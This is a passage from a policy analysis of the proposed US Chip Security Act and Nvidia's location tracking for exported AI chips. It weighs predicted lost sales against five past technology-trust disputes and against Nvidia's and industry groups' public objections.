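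Suppose 20 neoclouds in a country each want 1,000 chips. Without location checks, Washington approves eight of them. With the checks, it approves 15, but two of those refuse to be tracked and buy nothing. Sales rise from 8,000 chips to 13,000. At the $15,000 profit per chip assumed earlier, Nvidia gains $75 million a year despite the two refusals. If Washington would have approved all 20 without the checks, the same two refusals reduce sales from 20,000 chips to 18,000, and Nvidia loses $30 million.

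The letter's prediction is most plausible in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where licences now limit sales, and least plausible in Europe. Estimating the overall effect requires counting both the new licences and the customers who refused and left.

CSIS suggests making verification voluntary and offering American technology on simpler terms to companies that accept it, which might achieve the gain with fewer drawbacks. Norwegian neoclouds that dislike tracking could ignore the offer, while Malaysian ones that badly want chips could take it. But smugglers could also decline, so the government would have to treat unverified buyers in risky countries more strictly, leaving verification voluntary only in places where buyers did not need it.

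US rules do not yet give buyers much reward for being tracked. The November exemption for the five countries depends on where a company has its headquarters. An American cloud company in Malaysia can qualify without a location check, while a Malaysian neocloud that runs Fleet Intelligence on every chip still needs a licence. BIS may treat its application more favourably, as Rudometkin hopes, but Nvidia's announcement included no government promise to do so.

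Location checks are also relevant only to the country licences, which BIS justified by the risk that buyers would divert chips. The checks would not have saved Aolani's credit, and even perfect location data would not change sales to neoclouds with many Chinese tenants.

BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Chipmakers and neoclouds could ask in their comments for an exemption for foreign companies whose chips pass regular location checks. If BIS agreed, the claim in the June letter could be tested by comparing Malaysian neoclouds that adopted the checks with similar companies that did not. If the claim is right, the adopters should get chips sooner and in larger numbers.

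## What earlier technology trust disputes cost in sales

Evidence on how neoclouds react to Nvidia's tracking will take months or years to appear, so this section draws on five older disputes over trust in technology that have already played out: the Clipper chip, American cloud services after the Snowden disclosures, American satellites under arms export rules, Micron's memory chips in China, and ASML's chipmaking machines in Taiwan. Sellers lost almost their whole market in one case and no detectable sales in another. Many of the loss estimates came from people with a stake in the outcome, and some of the best-known ones turned out far too high.

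### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, developed it. Officials would hold a copy of each chip's secret key "in escrow", meaning in safekeeping, and investigators could use it to decrypt a suspect's calls. The government disclosed this access when it announced the chip, but many people still distrusted the chip.

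The cryptographer Matt Blaze lists their objections in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Criminals had no reason to use a system the government had said it could decrypt. Nobody outside the government could examine the chip's secret cipher. Companies would also have to buy special hardware just as ordinary software was becoming fast enough to do the job. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T, found a flaw in the access mechanism that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has criticised the Chip Security Act, incorrectly describes the flaw as a way for unauthorised people to get in.

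AT&T's TSD-3600E was the only commercial phone product that ever used the Clipper chip. A declassified briefing published by the privacy group EPIC (1993) describes a government plan to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices at about $1,000 each, or $9 million. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's notes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. The project was defunct by 1996.

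AT&T therefore lost nearly all of its possible private customers, although the market for such devices may never have been large. Blaze blames both the escrowed keys and the price. The briefing gives roughly the same price for a version with DES, the standard cipher of the time, so Clipper does not seem to have made the device more expensive. But a $1,000 phone accessory might have sold badly with any cipher. The harm the chip could do to sales could not be judged from its cost, which was $26 once programmed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, or less than 3% of the price of the device.

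No published forecast of Clipper's lost sales is available to test. The large figures from the encryption debate came later and measured other costs. McCullagh (1998), *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, reported an April 1998 estimate by the institute, a Washington think tank, that export controls on encryption could cost the United States up to $96 billion over five years, or $140 billion with a key escrow system. The extra $44 billion was the cost of implementing the system, not of lost sales to customers who distrusted it. Gillogly (1998), *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, gives the study's low estimate and adds that its main author considered it the first systematic estimate from outside the high-tech industry. A high estimate was still useful to technology companies, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes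 as lobbying Congress to loosen the controls.

Like the Clipper chip in AT&T's device, a location check relies on a secret key in the hardware and responds to an outsider. But people bought AT&T's device to keep their calls private, and the government's access defeated that purpose. A neocloud buys GPUs for computation, which a location check doesn't interfere with. Clipper is a better guide to how buyers might react to a kill switch, which could stop the computation they are paying for.

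### Cloud sales after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance, including PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine large American technology companies. Many foreign customers of American cloud services already feared such surveillance, and the documents gave them evidence of it.

Two months later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the first prominent forecast of the damage. In *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, Castro (2013) predicted that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion from 2014 to 2016. He took a projection that customers outside the United States would spend $113.9 billion on cloud services in 2016, and assumed that American companies would have won 75%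 of it without the leaks. He lowered that share to 65% in one scenario and 55% in the other, for 2016 losses of $11.4 billion and $22.8 billion. Smaller losses in 2014 and 2015 make up the rest of each total.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed drop of 10 or 20 percentage points. Castro based that assumption on a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ran among its members within weeks of the leaks. Among those outside the United States, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. Castro called the data "still thin". A cancelled project also differs from a permanent loss of market share, since the project may have been small or the customer may come back.

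ITIF wanted the US government to disclose more about its surveillance, and a high cost to industry helped that case. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among its current donors, but does not show who funded ITIF in 2013.

*The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, from the research company Forrester, then put the possible loss much higher, at $180 billion by 2016. Its analyst, James Staten, added losses from American customers who would avoid American providers for their foreign business, and losses to foreign providers whose own governments also spied. At least $100 billion of the total would have fallen on companies outside the United States. Staten called the scenario "probably unrealistic", and TahawulTech reported that he admitted he had "purposely inflated" the numbers to make a point about ITIF's reasoning. Two years later, Henderson (2015),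 in *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers*, omitted this warning and described the $180 billion as Forrester's prediction of what US cloud providers could lose.

Forrester surveyed more than 3,000 businesses in mid-2014 and found that about 26% of companies outside the United States had stopped or reduced spending on internet-based services from American firms. Henderson reports that 34% cited fear of surveillance. If that means 34% of the companies that had cut back, about 9% of all the non-US companies cut spending because they feared surveillance. Others wanted to support domestic companies or had to follow rules about storing data in their own country.

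Ferrara (2015), in *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates*, estimated from a survey that American companies would lose just over $500 million in cloud revenue from 2014 to 2016, about a fortieth of ITIF's low forecast for the same years. Including outsourcing raised his estimate to $47 billion. That is more than ITIF's high forecast, but ITIF counted only cloud services. Both of Ferrara's figures are projections made before 2016 began, not measured losses.

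The survey also shows that stated distrust is a poor predictor of what customers do. More than half of the respondents did not trust American outsourcers with sensitive information, but far fewer had moved their business. Most had found encryption a cheaper solution, and more than 90% of those surveyed in Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* said the leak had led to more use of it. A customer that encrypts its data and keeps the key can go on using an American cloud even if it suspects the NSA of spying.

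In June 2015, ITIF (2015) said the damage would "likely far exceed" $35 billion because it now believed the whole American technology industry had suffered.

*Price of Privacy in the Cloud* (Wilkie, 2019) used company revenue instead of surveys, comparing 51 American cloud providers with 60 foreign ones before and after June 2013. Growth at the American companies fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the foreign ones, which Wilkie converted into a loss of $18 billion over six quarters. Some of that loss may have come from a price war in April 2014, when cloud companies cut prices by up to 65%, because lower prices reduce revenue even if no customer leaves. But the gap was wider in the three quarters before the price war, at about 21 points, so the price cuts can't explain all of it.

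The size of Wilkie's estimate is still hard to believe. His growth rates are quarterly, and growth 11 points lower for six straight quarters would leave revenue at about half of what it would have been. His comparison also appears to give a small hosting company the same weight as Amazon, so a slowdown at many small American firms could produce a large average effect without much money leaving the country.

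Wilkie's data on free trials of Microsoft's cloud may be more informative, since price cannot affect the use of a free product. Usage fell sharply after the leaks and took about six months to recover. American users took slightly longer to return than Europeans, which is odd if the main problem was foreigners' distrust of the United States. This suggests that customers delayed and most did not leave for good.

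Later market shares show no lasting move to European providers either. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that European companies' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70%. The American share might have been even higher without Snowden. Distrust has also created a market for "sovereign" cloud infrastructure, which keeps data under local control. Gartner forecasts that worldwide spending on it will reach $80.4 billion in 2026, according to ITdaily's *Global sovereign cloud market grows, Europe on track for second place*. But $47.4 billion of that is in China, which never depended much on American clouds, and Gartner links the growth to current geopolitical tension.

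The main difference for buyers of AI chips is that encryption won't help. An owner who distrusts a chip's firmware can block the location check at the firewall, but then the chip fails the check. However, a location check reveals far less than PRISM did, and nobody has leaked proof that the US government has abused one.

### American satellites under arms export rules

In 1999 the US government moved export licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which applied its arms export rules, known as ITAR. Congress had ordered the change after two American companies allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed. Customers worried that an American licence would arrive late, come with restrictions or never arrive, although the satellites themselves contained no new feature to distrust. European makers began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites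 without controlled American parts.

The industry reported heavy losses almost immediately. A 2001 study covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* found that Californian makers had lost $1.2 billion in revenue in 2000 and that the American share of the world market had fallen by 30 points to 45%. FlightGlobal attributes these figures to the Satellite Industry Association, which represented the companies, and reports that American makers won 13 orders in 2000 and European makers 16. The 30-point fall compares that single year with a ten-year average of 75%. With so few orders, a few decisions can change the share substantially. If four of the 16 European orders had gone to American companies, the American share would have been 59%.

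A larger estimate came from the Aerospace Industries Association, another trade group, which wanted Congress to relax the rules. According to Space War, the group said American makers had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory asked companies about sales lost to licensing problems. They reported $2.35 billion for 2003 to 2006, or about $590 million a year. The two estimates differ in scope and period, and even the lower one relied on companies that disliked the rules to say why they had lost orders.

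The loss of market share did not last. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that American companies had 63% of the world market in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. Their share was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, although the arms rules still applied until November 2014. This recovery contradicts the forecast of William Reinsch, a former export-control official who then led a trade group. He called the lost share "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

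Hoffner gives several other reasons for the fall. The dot-com crash bankrupted the American satellite companies Iridium and Globalstar, and European governments were investing in their own space industries anyway. The statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, usually at least three years after it was ordered. Some sales in the 1996–98 figures therefore date from the early 1990s, when the arms rules also applied. The first ITAR-free satellite appeared in the revenue figures only in April 2005, so such satellites can hardly explain a decline that started years earlier.

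But the recovery doesn't prove that the rules were harmless. The American share might have exceeded 69% without them, and some customers did leave. The Space Review noted that no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export controls after the rules changed. Satellite Today (2000) wrote that it might be impossible to tell how much of the decline came from the rules. Worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue had just fallen from $11.8 billion to under $10 billion in a year, so American companies would have lost sales even with a constant share.

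Foreign competitors also found it difficult to do without American parts. Thales Alenia Space had abandoned its ITAR-free satellite range by 2013, and the State Department discovered that the company's most profitable model had contained controlled American components all along. Anyone who wants to sell an AI chip free of American control would face a similar problem and would also have to replace Nvidia's software.

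The satellite case resembles the Chip Security Act in that a US law makes a product less attractive abroad, and existing licence rules already cause much of the damage to sales. However, it is weak evidence about how a technical feature affects sales. It also shows that lost sales are not the same as economic losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the US economy usually loses only a fraction of the value of the lost exports, because the workers and factories can produce something else.

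### Micron in China

In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips after a cybersecurity review, but it published no technical evidence. Many observers saw the review as retaliation because it came a few months after Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports to China.

Micron warned investors that the decision put a substantial part of its sales to Chinese customers at risk. The company was well placed to know, but it also had a legal reason to be pessimistic, since shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk it omitted than over one that never materialised. By late 2025 Micron was reportedly preparing to stop selling server memory to data centres in China while still supplying Chinese phone and car makers. The damage seems to have been concentrated among data centre operators, the kind of customers who also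 buy AI chips.

The loss is not visible in Micron's total revenue. Micron took in $13.6 billion in the quarter to November 2025 and forecast $50 billion, plus or minus $1 billion, for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year. Demand from AI data centres had pushed up memory prices everywhere. If Chinese data centres would otherwise have bought another $1 billion of Micron's memory in that last quarter, the lost sales would be no larger than the forecast's margin of error.

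In 2023 memory was in oversupply, so a chip that a Chinese state company refused was hard to sell elsewhere. During the 2026 boom, another buyer would probably have taken it. The restriction may therefore have cost Micron more profit in its first year than in its third, even if customers refused more chips in the third.

One way to measure the loss is to compare Micron's server-memory sales to Chinese customers with those of its South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK Hynix, which did not face the restriction. All three suffered from the 2023 slump and benefited from the later boom, and Beijing's support for Chinese memory makers would have reduced sales at all three. A gap between Micron's sales and its rivals' would therefore be better evidence of the restriction's effect than a fall in Micron's sales considered by itself.

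Micron's case is the closest of the five to what AI chips face in China, although it involved no tracking proposal. One difference is that memory chips are standardised, so a data centre can replace Micron's with a competitor's fairly easily, while a customer that leaves Nvidia has to adapt its software.

### ASML's machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits on advanced chips, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* cited anonymous sources who said that ASML and its customer TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable them remotely.

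In theory this is much more alarming to a buyer than a location check, because a foreign supplier could stop machines that TSMC's most valuable products depend on. American officials had been among those asking about it. But there is no sign that any customer cancelled an order because of the report, and no prominent forecast predicted that one would. ASML's total orders rose in the quarter of the report, fell sharply in the next and then recovered. The company blamed slow markets outside AI for the drop, and chipmakers' orders for such expensive machines vary a lot between quarters.

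The most obvious reason for the calm is that buyers had no other supplier. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) points out that only ASML can supply EUV machines, and The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) reports that TSMC is its biggest customer for them. A company that refused ASML's machines would have to give up making the most advanced chips.

The shutdown also served TSMC's interests, at least in the situation the sources described. TSMC did not want an invader to seize its factories, and it reportedly had its own ways to disable the machines. EUV machines need constant maintenance from ASML, so TSMC already depended on its supplier's cooperation. The customers most likely to object were in China, but export controls already barred them from buying EUV machines.

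Nvidia's position is weaker than ASML's. Its customers can buy from AMD, rent Google's chips or, in some countries, turn to Huawei. A Malaysian neocloud would also be much less sure than TSMC that its interests matched those of whoever controlled the kill switch. The ASML case is evidence that buyers will sometimes accept such a switch, but only under conditions that few AI chip sellers can count on.

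### What seems to decide the size of a loss

| Case | Feature or fear | Predicted loss | Observed loss | Other causes | Likeness to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Government can decrypt calls | No sales forecast; the 1998 figures concern wider encryption policy | Almost all private sales of one product | High price; software encryption | Low for a location check, higher for a kill switch |
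| US cloud services, 2013–16 | NSA access to customers' data | ITIF, $21.5–35 billion; Forrester, up to $180 billion including foreign companies | Disputed: Ferrara, about $0.5 billion, or $47 billion with outsourcing; Wilkie, $18 billion in six quarters | Price war; data-storage rules; preference for local suppliers | Medium; similar fear of US access, but customers could encrypt |
| US satellites, 1999–2014 | Late or refused US licences | Reinsch, market share "permanently lost" | Share fell from 63% to 41%, then rose to 69% | Dot-com crash; European investment; delay in the statistics | High for export rules, low for a technical feature |
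| Micron in China, from 2023 | Security risk alleged by China | Micron, a substantial part of its Chinese sales | Weak server sales in China; amount unclear | Memory prices; support for Chinese suppliers | High in China, low elsewhere |
| ASML in Taiwan, from 2024 | Remote shutdown | No prominent forecast | None visible | Weak demand outside AI | High for a kill switch, but ASML has no rival |

When customers are free to choose, lost sales seem to depend mostly on their alternatives. TSMC had no other supplier and kept buying, while some satellite operators went to Alcatel. A good substitute can also come from outside the industry, as software encryption did for Clipper, and a customer that can protect itself cheaply may not need a substitute. American cloud companies were probably also helped by how slow and risky it is to move a large company's data and software to another provider.

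A hostile government can cause lost sales even if customers have no complaint. The order against Micron applied to buyers whether or not they believed the allegation, and the Chinese companies that officials told to avoid the H20 were in the same position.

Proof of abuse seems to have had a limited effect on sales. The Snowden documents were by far the strongest evidence in any of the five cases, yet American companies went on to dominate the European cloud market. China published no evidence against Micron but still shut it out of part of the Chinese market. Proof might matter more when buyers can easily switch to another supplier, but none of the five cases had both strong proof and an easy alternative.

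The five cases chosen here cannot give a loss rate that can simply be applied to AI chip sales. They are well known because people argued about them, and a feature that customers accepted without complaint would rarely be studied. The losses are also in different units, and some are not really measurements. They range from near-total for Clipper to invisible for ASML, so an average would not describe either case. With only five cases and at least four conditions that may matter, several explanations fit equally well.

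The cases are more useful for judging what kind of loss to expect from a particular buyer. A Chinese state-owned data centre is in much the same position as Micron's former customers, so its government's orders matter more than its own opinion of the chip. A Norwegian neocloud is closer to a European cloud customer in 2013. It may dislike American access and say so in a survey, but it will probably keep buying until a rival offers a chip that runs its software about as well.

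## Nvidia's public opposition and its value as evidence

Nvidia probably knows better than anyone how its customers would react to a chip governance feature, and it has warned publicly that remote controls in chips would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also benefits if Congress believes the damage would be large. But its best-known warning was about remote shutdown, and in November 2026 it decided to require location tracking for some of its customers.

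### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* on its blog in early August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company. Nvidia was responding both to some American policymakers and researchers who wanted remote controls in exported chips and to some customers who suspected that the chips already had them.

Nvidia first pointed out that its chips are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centres. It regards a control that can disable them without the owner's knowledge or consent as a deliberate vulnerability, which hackers and hostile governments would look for. The owner can't remove a control built into the hardware, so the flaw would be permanent. Engineers normally use several layers of security so that no single failure can shut down a system, and a kill switch would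 create a single point of failure. Nvidia compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It added that people lose confidence in a system merely because a government backdoor exists, citing the Clipper chip.

This is a strong argument against a kill switch. A thief who stole the shutdown key could stop chips in many countries at once, and requiring several independent approvals would reduce that risk but not remove it. The prediction about lost confidence is less certain. ASML's customers kept buying machines that ASML could reportedly disable, although they had no other supplier.

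Nvidia wrote almost nothing about location. It did not mention the Chip Security Act, and it used the word "spyware" only in the title and the last paragraph, without defining it. It came closest to discussing location when it rejected a comparison between kill switches and the "find my phone" feature on smartphones. It argued that phone features are acceptable because they are optional software that the user controls. It also said it had always supported monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

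By that standard, Nvidia had no objection to location software that an owner chooses to install. A legal mandate is a harder case, because the owner would know about the check but could not refuse it. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, an unsigned rebuttal by supporters of the bill, quotes Nvidia's sentence about user-controlled software to defend location checks but omits the word "optional".

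### The trade associations' objections

Two weeks before Nvidia's post, seven trade associations made a different case in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, dated 21 July 2025. They objected to location checks themselves, which nobody had tested on a global scale, for reliability, or against people trying to cheat. They also raised the problem of offline data centres, but did not mention kill switches. They asked Congress to give enforcement agencies more resources and let the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a technical study before requiring anything.

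Supporters replied that the technology already worked, because engineers had run location checks on Nvidia's H100. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the engineers needed only publicly available software. *Separating Fact From Fiction* adds that the associations had set an impossible condition by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it as a reason for doubt.

The prototype shows that the check can work on a chip whose owner wants it to, but it is much weaker evidence that the check would work across a million chips, some of them held by smugglers. A chipmaker could also have met the condition without any law, by running a large trial. Nvidia has since come close to doing so with Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips. This partly answers the objection about scale but not the one about cheating, because customers who install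 a free tool to look after their hardware have little reason to fool it.

The June 2026 text of the bill largely addresses disconnected data centres by allowing inspections instead of pings, but a foreign operator that doesn't want American visitors on site would still object.

On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The objection applies more to the original bill than to the June text, which would let a company comply without putting anything in a chip.

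The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies, made a more careful argument. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on the council's behalf that companies sometimes have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but that a government mandate would give foreign customers the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. He called allies' existing worries about that technology unfounded but "very real", and mentioned a European proposal, driven by fear of an American kill switch, to assess whether the EU relies too much on foreign cloud services.

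Flynn's argument does not depend on a flaw in the location check. If he is right, the same software could cost Nvidia little if the company requires it but much more if Congress does. His European example, though, concerns cloud services and a fear of shutdown.

### Which security objections apply to a location check

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made the most detailed security case against the bill. Many of its points, like Nvidia's, are much stronger against remote shutdown than against a location check.

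| Objection | Against a location check | Against remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The owner cannot remove a flaw | Weak if the check is software, which the maker can update | Strong if the switch is in hardware |
| Attackers could disable chips | Weak, because the check includes no command to stop a chip | Strong |
| Attackers could find out where chips are | Moderate | Weak, because a switch needs no location data |
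| Smugglers could defeat it | Moderate; they would have to extract a chip's key or go silent | Moderate; disconnecting the chip defeats a simple switch |
| Chips would run slower or use more power | Weak for an occasional ping | Depends on the design |
| Location does not reveal who is using the chip | Strong | Does not apply |
| Foreign customers would trust the product less | Plausible | Plausible, and probably a larger effect |

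The Center's concern about leaked locations is reasonable. The same chips go into military and government systems in the United States and allied countries, and an attacker who broke the check might learn where those systems are. A single ping gives only a rough location, but a complete list of chips, owners and addresses would be much more valuable to a spy. *Separating Fact From Fiction* replies that the data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion. That is less reassuring under the June text, which lets the Commerce Secretary keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

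The Center also warns that the location mechanism could give an attacker a way in. This risk is real, because any software that answers outside messages can contain a bug, but it is small if the check uses functions the chip already has. *Separating Fact From Fiction* points out that Nvidia's GPUs can already prove their configuration to a remote computer, and large cloud companies rely on this. An attacker would need a serious bug to turn the reply to a ping into control of the chip. Old chips are a bigger worry, because owners may keep using them after Nvidia stops fixing their software.

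The Center based its warning about shutdown on a clause in the Senate bill that told two departments to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work. It concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch. But the clause required only a study, and the June text drops that requirement. Supporters overstate their case when they write that the bill forbids kill switches, since it only bars officials from interpreting it as requiring them. The Center can still cite Representative Bill Foster's plan for chips that need a licence to operate.

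The objections to a location check are hardest to answer when they concern smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would take considerable research to develop. In a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's sponsors accepted that "no tool is foolproof". The smuggling objection conflicts with Nvidia's own argument, because a software control addresses the company's complaint about permanent flaws but is easier for smugglers to evade.

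The Center is also right that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company. This limits what the check can achieve but doesn't make the chip less secure for an honest buyer.

### How Nvidia changed its position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang was still denying any evidence of chip smuggling. That December Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, and Huang met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that he said at the time that he had repeatedly supported export controls. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 he declined Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify before the committee about sales to China and instead offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters.

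Warren, a critic of Nvidia, said in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the company had given $1 million to President Trump's inauguration. This donation does not measure what Nvidia spent on lobbying against the Chip Security Act.

On 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review published an interview with Foster, who co-sponsors the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when he raised technical safeguards they answered, "yeah, of course we can do this." He did not ask why the company wasn't already using such tools voluntarily. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

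Foster is a single witness and his account helps his bill, but it is still easy to believe. *Separating Fact From Fiction* quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since developed a tool that does much of what such verification requires. If Foster is right, Nvidia privately disagreed with its own trade association's claim that the measures might be infeasible. His account has no bearing on the prediction of lost sales, though, because Nvidia could think a feature is easy to build and still expect customers to hate it.

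Nvidia changed its public position within three weeks of the interview, during the scandal over Huang. On 30 November, it announced the new requirement for foreign neoclouds, created the post of chief compliance officer and a national security team, and backed legislation to give the new rules on remote access a firmer legal basis. It offered to work with Congress against smuggling, but did not endorse the Chip Security Act.

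The next day, Huang spent more than 11 hours answering House lawmakers' questions in private. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nvidia's position has changed a lot on smuggling, which Huang had denied and now acknowledges, but less on technology. Nvidia supported monitoring software in August 2025 and still does, and it has not announced any plan for a kill switch. However, it no longer holds that monitoring software should be optional, at least for neoclouds.

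### Opposition as a cost

Resistance from a manufacturer can delay a governance feature, and the delay does harm even if the feature eventually arrives. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* notes that industry strongly resisted earlier proposals for geofencing and kill switches, partly because they might affect international sales, and that the proposals either stalled or became much weaker.

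*Separating Fact From Fiction* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill eight months after the trade associations asked it to wait. At the 2024 rate, smugglers would have moved roughly 93,000 chips in that time.

The opposition can't be responsible for all the chips smuggled during the delay. Congress is slow even with bills that nobody opposes, and smugglers would have evaded some of the checks. Suppose that the associations and Nvidia caused two of the eight months of delay, and that location checks would have stopped 30% of smuggling. Their opposition then let through about 7,000 chips.

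Those chips are not lost sales for Nvidia, which earns a profit on a chip whether or not a smuggler later takes it to China. The smuggling harms American security, not the company. But Nvidia would also lose money from the delay if location checks would have led Washington to approve more exports. In the earlier example of 20 neoclouds, the checks raised Nvidia's profit by $75 million a year, so each month of delay would lose it about $6 million. Its opposition suggests that it did not expect such a gain, or that it cared more about avoiding a mandate.

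Some of the delay may have been useful. The June 2026 text allows twice as much time as the original bill, begins with an assessment and accepts inspections. These changes resemble what the associations wanted, although Congress did not give the standards agency the leading role. A badly designed check that Nvidia had to replace after a year could have done more harm than the delay.

Nvidia can also make chip governance harder by refusing to help. Outsiders built the H100 prototype without Nvidia, but they can't put a check into every chip's firmware or make the check a condition of sale. Without Nvidia's help, the government would have to rely more on inspectors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has few of them.

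Even full cooperation from Nvidia has limits, because other companies resell its chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the December hearings, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Chris McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. He takes the case as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. The case also suggests that a location check would need the cooperation of server makers and distributors.

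### Opposition as evidence of lost sales

Nvidia's prediction deserves attention because its customers tell it things they would not tell a researcher. How much the prediction should change an analyst's mind depends on whether Nvidia would have said the same thing if it expected only a small loss.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a location check would cost Nvidia more than $1 billion a year. If Nvidia expected a loss that large, it would almost certainly object, say with 95% probability. But it would probably also object if it expected a smaller loss, say with 80% probability, because compliance takes work and one mandate can lead to another. Nvidia's objection should then raise the analyst's estimate only from 20% to about 23%. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar for any company that objects to most regulation.

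A blog post is particularly weak evidence because a company risks little by exaggerating in one. Nvidia also had an urgent reason to be emphatic in August 2025, when it was trying to convince Beijing that its chips were safe. It predicted that a kill switch would do "irreparable" harm to the American economy and national security but gave no estimate of lost sales.

The trade associations objected to the relevant feature but didn't give an estimate either. We also can't infer what Nvidia expects from their letters. ITI (2025) said in a letter on economic security that it works by consensus and that the letter was not any one company's position. A member that expects no loss has little reason to block the consensus, so the number of companies behind a letter is a poor guide to how many are worried.

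Securities filings are more reliable about amounts, because investors can sue over misleading filings, but they are less reliable about causes. When Nvidia warned of its H20 charge in April 2025, it did not say how much of the charge it attributed to the new licence rule, as Export Compliance Daily noted. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia blamed draft tracking bills but gave no figure. Filings may also lean pessimistic, like Micron's warning about China.

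Huang's statements on smuggling show how much the setting can matter. Under oath in December 2026, he said he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some chips to China. This does not prove that he knew when he publicly denied smuggling to reporters in May 2025, but a legislator who had relied on that denial would have badly underestimated the problem. Even under oath, McGuire found, Huang was evasive when senators asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which is the kind of number a cost estimate needs.

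Nvidia's actions when its own sales are at stake should count for more than its public statements. It risked losing foreign neoclouds to AMD when it required Fleet Intelligence. The same analyst starts with a 20% probability that the loss would be large. If Nvidia would have required the tool with 60% probability when it expected a small loss and 20% when it expected a large one, the announcement should lower the analyst's estimate to about 8%.

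But Nvidia was under political pressure. It made the announcement the day before House lawmakers questioned its chief executive, while Congress was considering a mandate. It might therefore have required the tool even if it expected to lose a lot of business. If the probability that it would require the tool despite expecting such losses was 50% rather than 20%, the analyst's estimate falls only to about 17%. The safest conclusion is that Nvidia expected the tool to cost it less than further trouble with Congress, though the tool's expected cost could still be large.

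Nvidia also limited the requirement to non-American neoclouds. These companies may be the customers most likely to divert chips, or the ones with the least power to refuse. Either way, the decision is poor evidence of how Microsoft or a European government would react. Flynn would add that customers might accept from Nvidia a requirement they would resent from Washington. We would learn more if Nvidia extended the tool to larger customers after the scandal had faded.

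### Did the kill-switch comparison create distrust?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act may have caused some of the distrust they warned about. A data-centre manager in Norway who hears location checks discussed together with kill switches and the Clipper chip could easily conclude that they are much the same. If so, some of the distrust comes from the public argument and might shrink if buyers understood the check better. Attributing all of it to the feature would then mean counting distrust that the opponents helped create as evidence that they were right.

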